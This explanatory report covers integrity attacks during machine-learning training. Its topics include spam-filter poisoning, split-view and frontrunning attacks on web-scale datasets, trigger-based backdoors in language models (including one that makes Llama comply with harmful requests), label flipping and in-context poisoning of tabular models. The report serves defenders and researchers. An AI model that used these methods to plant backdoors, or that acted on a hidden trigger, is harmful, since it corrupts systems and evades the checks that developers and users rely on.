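# Training-data tampering and hyper-parameter manipulation: how they corrupt machine-learning models and how to detect them

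## What is an attack on a model's integrity during training?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. To build a spam filter, for instance, developers collect many messages, label each as spam or ordinary mail, and run a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the model's answers fit the labels. Someone who alters the examples, or the settings that control this adjustment, can therefore change what the finished model does without changing the software that runs it.

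An integrity attack is tampering that makes a model give wrong or biased outputs. Information security distinguishes it from stealing secrets, such as the model itself (a breach of confidentiality), and from making a service unusable (a breach of availability). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines a system's integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour. Tampering during training puts the fault in the model itself. Some other integrity attacks come after training and leave the model unchanged, as when someone puts a sticker on a road sign to fool a sound model.

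### How a spam filter learns

Suppose a small e-mail provider wants its own spam filter. It gathers 20,000 messages, and people label each one "spam" or "legitimate". A program then turns every message into a row of 502 numbers, called features. They record how often each of 500 words occurs, how many links the message contains, and how old the sender's domain is. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of spam between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the 502 weights and the constant, which are the model's parameters.

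To adjust them, the provider needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss on a spam message is about 0.11 if the model gives it a 90% chance of being spam, and about 2.30 if the model gives it a 10% chance. The training program computes the average loss over the training messages, uses the gradient to find which way each parameter should move to lower it, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats.

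The size of that step is set by the learning rate, a hyper-parameter, which people or a search program choose instead of learning it from the data. The number of passes through the data and the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small are also hyper-parameters. To choose these settings and test the result, the provider divides its messages into a training set of 14,000, a validation set of 3,000 and a test set of 3,000. It trains several models with different hyper-parameters and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. It then measures that model on the test set, which it has not used for training or for choosing settings.

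### Who can reach in, and where

An outsider needs no access to the system to tamper with training data while it is being collected. A spam filter, for example, has to learn from mail that strangers send. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describe large-scale efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Anyone whose web pages end up in a language model's training data can tamper with it in the same way. A data contributor, who sells or donates a batch of messages, can do more because they put together the whole batch. Neither the outsider nor the contributor can see the rest of the data. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, call this ability to write data without reading it "contribute", and consider it unusually common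 and destructive in AI.

Labels come from users who press a "report spam" button, hired annotators or staff, and any of them can mark messages wrongly. Even when labellers are honest, an attacker can still corrupt the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes an example so slightly that its true label still fits, yet the model learns the wrong lesson from it.

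Once the messages are stored on a server, they are within reach of insiders, who have legitimate access to the data, code or machines, and of intruders who have stolen an insider's credentials. Anyone who can write to the storage can change messages after all checks on them are finished. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a training program only has to read its data, so the provider can deny it write permission. They also distinguish lasting changes from transient ones. An edit to the stored messages remains there for an investigator to find, whereas an edit to messages on their way into the training run leaves the stored copy unchanged.

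The next step is feature selection, the choice of which input variables the model may use. An analyst could drop the age of the sender's domain, and the filter would lose a good clue to throwaway addresses. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes a related attack on systems that sort unlabelled data into clusters. In this attack, called "denial of features", the attacker reverses the weightings so that the most informative features drop out. Outsiders can also influence feature selection indirectly. Cinà and colleagues cite attacks that use poisoned data to mislead automatic selection methods.

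Hyper-parameters are usually set in a configuration file or a launch command, which outsiders can't easily reach directly. Engineers often edit them for good reasons, so a malicious edit looks much like a routine one. During the run, an insider can also alter the training code, the libraries it calls or its random-number generator, or overwrite the parameters directly. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude changes to parameters, because random noise in the weights makes the loss jump, and developers can see the jump by comparing against saved checkpoints. They worry more about someone replacing the whole model with another one.

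The last step an attacker can target is model selection. Removing the phishing messages from the validation set can change which candidate model is chosen without altering any of the candidates. A provider that hires a cloud service to train its filter gives that service control over nearly all of these steps, and keeps only the finished model and its own test messages.

Estimates of how likely these attacks are rely on judgement. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as "moderately likely", but neither rating is based on a count of incidents. The better reason to take access seriously is that, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker who already has access will often find ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic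 literature.

### What the attacker wants

Indiscriminate damage makes the spam filter unreliable on all kinds of mail. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers added long runs of words from ordinary mail to the spam in the training data. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate messages.

A targeted attack makes a model fail only in cases the attacker chooses. For example, a spam filter sends mail from one law firm to the spam folder but sorts all other mail correctly. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. To create one in a spam filter, the attacker puts an odd phrase into some of the training spam and gets those messages labelled legitimate. The trained filter then lets through messages containing that phrase.

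Bias against a group is broader than a targeted error and narrower than general damage. For example, the filter might discard far more legitimate mail from people who write in a minority language. The closest category in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is subpopulation poisoning, which affects everyone who shares certain features. It requires a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the group.

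Researchers use different names for these attacks. Cinà and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues classify indiscriminate damage to a model as an availability attack, because a useless model is effectively unavailable. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from the German Federal Office for Information Security, does the same, but notes in a footnote that such attacks result from a large-scale violation of the integrity of the system's output. They are therefore integrity attacks too, since someone has tampered with the system and its outputs are wrong. Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

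### Why a compromised model can pass its test

Suppose that an honest training run yields a filter that gets 97% of the 3,000 test messages right. That is 90 mistakes. With invented but plausible figures, the attacks would look like this:

| Tampering | Mistakes on the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 97.0% |
| Indiscriminate damage | 600 | 80.0% |
| Targeted: the filter blocks all 6 messages from one law firm | 96 | 96.8% |
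| Backdoor, with no trigger in the test set | 90 | 97.0% |
| Group bias: the filter blocks 33 instead of 3 of 150 legitimate minority-language messages | 120 | 96.0% |

Only the indiscriminate attack stands out in the measured accuracy. Random sampling shifts that figure by about 0.3 percentage points (one standard error) for such a filter, so the effect of the law firm's six messages is too small to detect. The biased filter loses only one point of overall accuracy, but the share of the group's legitimate mail that it blocks rises from 2% to 22%. The provider has no untampered version of the filter for comparison, so it checks the measured 96% against a target of perhaps 95% and puts the filter into service.

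Berghoff and colleagues make the same point with traffic signs. They argue that a test catches a general loss of accuracy, but an attack on stop signs alone affects only a small fraction of the test set, so developers should choose their metrics carefully. Separate figures for each language would expose the biased filter in the table, but not the backdoor, because natural messages almost never contain the trigger and only the attacker knows what it is.

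The test set may also be poisoned. If the provider draws it at random from the same data as the training set, it will include some of the poisoned examples with their false labels, and the test will count a filter's answers as correct when they match those labels.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not set the parameters. The victim does, by training, and the attacker has to choose poison with that later step in mind. Cinà and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Slightly simplified:

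> Attacker: choose Dₚ from Δ so as to maximise L(V, θ*)
>
> Victim: θ* = the θ that minimises 𝓛(D ∪ Dₚ, θ)

D is the honest training data and Dₚ is the poison. The victim sees only the combined set, D ∪ Dₚ. θ is the model's parameters, and 𝓛 is the training loss, including any penalty on large weights. The trained model is θ*, the parameters that minimize 𝓛. V is a set of clean messages outside the training data, and L is the model's loss on them, which the attacker wants to be high. Δ is the set of manipulations open to the attacker, who may, for instance, be limited to changes too small for a person to notice. Δ nearly always limits the poisoning rate ε, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If 420 of 14,000 training messages are poisoned, ε = 3%.

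That version describes indiscriminate damage. In Cinà and colleagues' version for targeted attacks, the attacker instead minimises L(V, θ*) + L(Vₜ, θ*), where Vₜ holds the target messages with the labels the attacker wants them to get. In a backdoor attack, Vₜ holds messages that contain the trigger. Minimising the second term causes the harm, while minimising the first keeps the model accurate on clean mail so that it passes its test.

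A case small enough to work by hand shows the two levels at once. Imagine a cruder filter with a single parameter θ, the typical number of links in legitimate mail. The provider estimates θ by least squares, which amounts to taking the average, and the filter flags any message with more than θ + 3 links. From 97 honest messages that average 2 links it gets θ* = 2, so it flags a spam message with 6 links. Now the attacker slips in 3 messages, labelled legitimate, with x links each. The victim's minimisation gives

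> θ* = (97 × 2 + 3x) / 100 = 2 + 0.03 × (x − 2)

With x = 40, the average rises to 3.14 and the limit to 6.14, so the 6-link spam gets through. If the provider removes messages with more than 20 links before training, the attacker can raise the limit to at most 5.54, which still blocks the 6-link spam. The shift in the average equals the poisoning rate times the distance between the poison and the honest average, so the defender can keep the shift small by limiting either one.

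Larger models don't follow such a simple rule, and the problem is hard for the attacker too. To measure the exact effect of one choice of poison, the attacker has to retrain the whole model. Cinà and colleagues found that exact solutions took too much computation for deep neural networks, so attackers use shortcuts, such as preparing the poison on a stand-in model and hoping that it works on the real one. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in practice. Simple backdoors don't need optimisation, because the attacker just picks a trigger and a false label.

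The victim's line in the formula is also idealised. A real run stops before it reaches the exact minimum, and the learning rate, the order of the data and the random starting point all affect where it stops. A more accurate form is θ* = W(D ∪ Dₚ, λ), where W is the whole training procedure and λ is its hyper-parameters. This form also covers an insider who leaves Dₚ empty and changes λ. Checks on the data then find nothing wrong, because the data has not been tampered with.

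### How official bodies classify the changes

Berghoff and colleagues treat poisoned data mainly as a problem of data acquisition. For the training phase, they list three threats: adding poisoned data, changing the hyper-parameters, and changing the parameters directly. They write that all three assume a rather powerful attacker with full access to the developer's IT infrastructure. That assumption looks too strong for hyper-parameters, since an engineer may only need permission to edit one configuration file. They call for cryptographic protection of intermediate results, thorough logging of the training process, and checks on the reliability of staff, measures that apply to such an insider as well as to a powerful intruder.

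ETSI divides poisoning into three kinds. Data set poisoning puts wrong or wrongly labelled data into the training set, algorithm poisoning interferes with the learning process, and model poisoning replaces the finished model. A changed learning rate would presumably count as algorithm poisoning, but ETSI's example is a party that cheats in federated learning, where many parties train parts of a model separately. ETSI also warns that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm can modify it so that it errs on certain samples but still performs correctly on the client's test set.

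*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is written for organisations that want to rank their risks. Its *Model Manipulation* category covers changes to a model's weights, architecture, configuration and execution environment, and it lists insiders with access to development or deployment as one route. It rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a separate RAND study of generative AI, identifies 31 classes of weakness, so the number of categories depends a good deal on who defines them.

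Hyper-parameters get the least attention. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include them among eight kinds of asset to protect. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have, covering training data, labels, source code and the model's parameters, but give hyper-parameters no separate entry. They discuss hyper-parameters later, in a passage on attackers who control the training code or hyper-parameters, and conclude that defence "remains challenging". They suggest that methods for proving programs correct might help, although the randomness in training makes such proofs harder.

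## How is data poisoned while it is being collected?

Outsiders have their best chance of poisoning data while developers are collecting it. Spam filters, which keep retraining on new mail, were an early target.

### Spam filters, 2004 to 2008

Boing Boing (2004) described a simple version of the idea. A spammer picks a word and scatters it through a large batch of spam. Once recipients have reported the messages, their filters block legitimate mail containing the word. Someone could even target a single person by repeatedly sending them such messages.

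People called this "Bayesian poisoning", after the filters of the time, which used past mail to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam. The name also covered padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past the filter, which is not data poisoning unless the filter later learns from the message. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published tests of both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. Padding with random words hardly worked. One filter let through only 0.04% of the padded messages. Poisoning worked better in a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision (the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

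Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack on a filter that retrained on its own classifications. Each poison message contained a single made-up word, which diluted the evidence attached to every real spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's catch rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. About a hundred real spam messages got through, or one for every 3,400 poison messages. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

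Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues cast doubt on the first half of that verdict by attacking SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. They let the attacker write the body of a message but not its header, and assumed that the victim would always label the attack messages as spam. Those labels were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the attack. In the "dictionary attack", every message contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it.

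The 1% figure somewhat understates how much poison the attack used, because the poisoned messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the other messages combined. The poisoning rate ε was therefore 2% by message and nearly 90% by word, so any claim about how little poison an attack needs depends on the unit.

Nelson and colleagues' second attack, the focused attack, targeted one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets, though the test had only 20. A defence that discarded any message whose addition made the filter noticeably worse caught every dictionary-attack message in a small trial. It missed the focused attack because those messages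 affect how the filter classifies mail that has not yet arrived.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, remarked that the new attacks closely resembled the 2004 experiment and reported seeing no spammer use them in the four years between. The campaigns against Gmail's filter that Vassilev and colleagues describe came years later.

### Web pages that change after someone lists them

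Someone who wants to poison a dataset drawn from the whole web doesn't know which pages the developers will collect, whereas a spammer can count on the victim's filter processing the mail. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around this problem.

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits how people distribute large image datasets. Storage costs and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An address may have shown a photograph of a dog when the maintainers listed it in 2021. If the owner then let the domain expire, anyone could buy it and replace the photograph, and people who downloaded the dataset later would get the new picture with the old caption.

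Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for lapsed domains. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were hosted on such domains. An attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the dataset, by buying some of these domains for $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images.

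To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought some of the domains, returned an error message to every request and kept a log. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack locally by training an image model on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the data. Attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to have a chosen image flagged as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

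The second route, frontrunning, needs control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and developers train on the copy rather than the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is present when the copying program reaches the page stays in that copy permanently. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when to make the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without editing any articles themselves, that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%, with a range from under 1% to 25%. They don't expect anyone to reach such figures, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive users, but an attacker would need to poison far fewer articles than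 that.

Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any picture that has changed, and the researchers built the check into the most popular download tool. The check also rejects pictures that changed for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint, mostly because websites resize and re-encode images. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, came without hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until moderators have reviewed recent edits.

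Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the first route, searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The only match in the 2018 dataset belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and a sample from LAION-400M contained nothing malicious. However, a hash can't help with a page that was already malicious when the maintainers first saw it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully.

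### How much poison does a language model need?

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. This was reassuring because larger language models train on more text, so an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

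The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and they repeated every combination three times.

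The researchers implanted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

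The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, which makes 420,000 poisoned tokens. For the largest model the poisoning rate is

> ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need under the older assumption that poison must make up 0.1% of the data, a level used in earlier experiments.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | ε with 250 documents | Documents needed for ε = 0.1% |
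|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

One person could write 250 web pages, or generate them with a program, in an afternoon. At 0.00016% of the data, those pages would leave its overall statistics practically unchanged.

In the toy filter that averages links, more clean data weakens the poison because every honest message pulls the average back. More clean text doesn't have the same effect on a rare trigger phrase. A plausible explanation, though the experiment doesn't isolate it, is that clean documents almost never contain the phrase, so they give the model little reason to unlearn what the poisoned ones taught it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include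 poison, and they point out that larger models learn more from each example.

The pattern held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, which they taught to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. There they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples decided the outcome even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to the success rate S, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the whole dataset:

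> S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the curve, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when n = 1,000, and about 34 when the dataset is 100 times larger (n = 100,000). Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact formula deserves little weight.

The learning rate, a hyper-parameter, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised that number from 20 to 90. Someone able to raise the learning rate could therefore make another person's poison work better without adding more poisoned examples.

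The figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks. A model easily learns to produce gibberish, which does limited harm. The experiments didn't try to make a model write insecure code or misuse its tools when working as an agent, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more examples. The backdoor that overrides refusals came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which strangers can't usually supply by publishing a web page.

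They also did not show that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and some of their evidence suggests the opposite. Training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and briefly training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on examples that taught it to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it. This test favoured the defender, who in practice wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Other researchers have found that backdoors planted after the first stage can persist through safety training, especially in larger models. The largest model in this study had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

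### False medical text

Unlike a backdoor, medical misinformation in training data needs no trigger and can do harm when a user asks an ordinary question. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The models they trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that these models still did well on tests, much as the backdoored spam filter still scores 97%. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* later that year, similarly found that fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples barely changed the models' benchmark scores.

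One token in 100,000 is about six times the share of poison in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, but the two numbers aren't really comparable. A made-up trigger almost never appears in unpoisoned text, whereas depression and blood pressure come up often, and the true statements about them compete with the false ones. So it isn't safe to assume that a constant number of false medical articles is enough at any scale. Rare subjects should be easier targets, and Alber and colleagues' supplement shows that the names of specific drugs are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile.

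Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, that language models rely heavily on "unverified training data". In The Pile, most mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed's papers and abstracts, which outsiders can't freely edit, so an attacker could tamper mainly with the other sources. Another dataset might contain a different mix. Carew, who reviewed the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, considered the use of a single dataset a significant limitation.

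### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but other studies found that it helps the defender. In 2023, for example, Rando and Tramèr could not implant a universal backdoor through human preference ratings when they poisoned less than about 5% of them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poison has no effect until someone adds clean data.

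Clarke and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. It produced 5,000 lists that contained no German. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it shares its starting parameters with the model that wrote the data. But a fresh copy trained on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none. A new copy trained on the combined lists gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

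Training for the same number of steps on the poison alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4%. With the dataset held at 30,000 examples, the effect was zero at ε = 0, peaked at 58.7% at ε = 30%, and fell back to zero at ε = 100%.

They explain it as a problem of telling two clues apart. In the poisoned examples the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and the model finds it easier to connect the German trait with the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait. That rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

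> L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger. There are nₚ poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change what the model associates with the task and with the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3%.

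Adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, even when the data contains no hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, under an instruction that asked for this behaviour. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. Mixing in clean examples raised the figure to 15.7%.

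A developer who buys a batch of data might test it by training a small model on that batch alone, then merge it with the rest if nothing looks wrong. Clarke and colleagues show that this test can miss a backdoor that the merged data would create. Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Apart from the digit classifier, they tested only two small language models, which they fine-tuned on data they had poisoned themselves, and they haven't tested training from scratch. Their formula also doesn't explain one result, in which Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

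### Poison Fountain and other public campaigns

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began openly asking website owners to poison AI training data. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people involved in developing AI started the project. Participating owners link to pages of deliberately wrong material, hoping the programs that collect training text will follow the links. Much of the material is computer code that looks correct but contains small errors. By April, supporters wanted to supply a terabyte of this material every day by the end of the year, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026).

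The organisers claim that small quantities of poison can significantly damage a language model. This only superficially resembles the finding of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents worked because they all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Those documents came to a megabyte or two of text. A terabyte a day is several hundred thousand times as much, but a stream of varied mistakes doesn't teach the model any one behaviour, and Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their training data. Subtle errors in code might still do some harm if they share a pattern.

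The terabyte is also a target for how much data the project serves. There are no public figures for how much of that data the AI companies' programs collect, or how much remains after the companies remove duplicates and low-quality pages, though both would be much more informative. In a forum discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, two participants argued about the project's effect, which nobody had measured. One saw no way that the leading developers would simply give up, and the other replied that making AI worse for a while would at least buy time.

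A false statement in a chatbot's answer is not enough to show that its training data was poisoned. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who, in the same year, published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for training to be the likely cause, despite Schneier's title. The chatbots probably found the page through a web search, in which case deleting it would fix the problem without retraining any model. Measuring Poison Fountain's effect on training would require comparing two models trained identically, except that only one was given the project's pages. No such comparison has been published.

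## How can data be altered in storage, labelling and feature selection?

Attackers who poison data through web pages or e-mail can only add examples, but an attacker with write access to the stored data can also change or delete existing ones.

Suppose 40 of the spam filter's 14,000 training messages contain a certain phrase, and all 40 are spam. To make the phrase look mostly legitimate, an outsider has to get at least 41 new messages that contain it, labelled as legitimate, into the training set. An insider only has to relabel 21 of the 40, because each relabelling removes a true example and adds a false one. The training set still contains 14,000 messages, so a size check would not detect the change. Deleting all 40 would leave the filter with no evidence about the phrase, but it would also reduce the count to 13,960.

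Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that anyone who can make arbitrary changes to data can also read and delete it. Read access helps the attacker because many attacks calculate their poison from the victim's data. Most researchers assume a weaker attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) reasoned that attackers usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, so they studied only additions.

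### Changes that leave no altered file

A training program loads stored files in small batches, converts them to numbers and often applies augmentation, which means randomly varying the data, such as by cropping a picture or replacing a word. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that the program does not write these variations back to the dataset.

An insider can hide a label flip in the code that loads the training data. On every pass through the data, the code might change "spam" to "legitimate" whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The model would learn the same thing it would have learned from an edited file, but the stored labels would all be correct and a hash of the files would still match. Read-only storage doesn't prevent this. The evidence is in the code, or in a record of the batches that reached the model.

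An insider can also edit the stored file, wait for the training run to finish and then restore the original. Only a version history or an access log would show the edit.

This is easier with some newer models because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, predict a missing label in a table by reading the labelled rows, called the context, at the moment of prediction. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) overwrote randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the row to be predicted, but with the wrong label. In tests on 30 datasets, one copy among at most 2,400 rows reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the true label had almost no effect, so the false label caused the reversals. Accuracy on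 other rows hardly changed.

If the system reads a live table, the attacker can delete the false row as soon as the system makes its prediction. Alparslan therefore recommends recording the context used for each prediction and checking it beforehand. An exact duplicate is easy to find this way. Alparslan used one to show that the weakness exists, and did not try to evade a check.

The harm an attacker can do depends on which edits the system permits. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL with 2,000 rows of labelled network traffic as context. When ten of the rows had a trigger and the false label "benign", TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context caused no systematic loss of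 accuracy, even when choosing 20% of them. The only selection rule tested was to prefer rows close to the opposite class, so a better rule might do more harm.

### Flipping labels

Label flipping changes the labels of some training examples but not the examples themselves. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this avoids the strange artefacts that could reveal an altered picture or text. It traces the method to a 2011 study by Biggio and colleagues, who flipped both random and carefully chosen labels.

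Their better-known 2012 experiment differs slightly because it added an example. It targeted the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They copied one image, gave the copy the other digit's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the model's errors on a validation set. In the runs they show, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label alone did much less harm. With only 100 training images, one image is about 1% of the data, and the attacker knew all the others.

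Random label flips are much weaker, and their effect depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. They gave a random share of the images a random wrong label and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean images.

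| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

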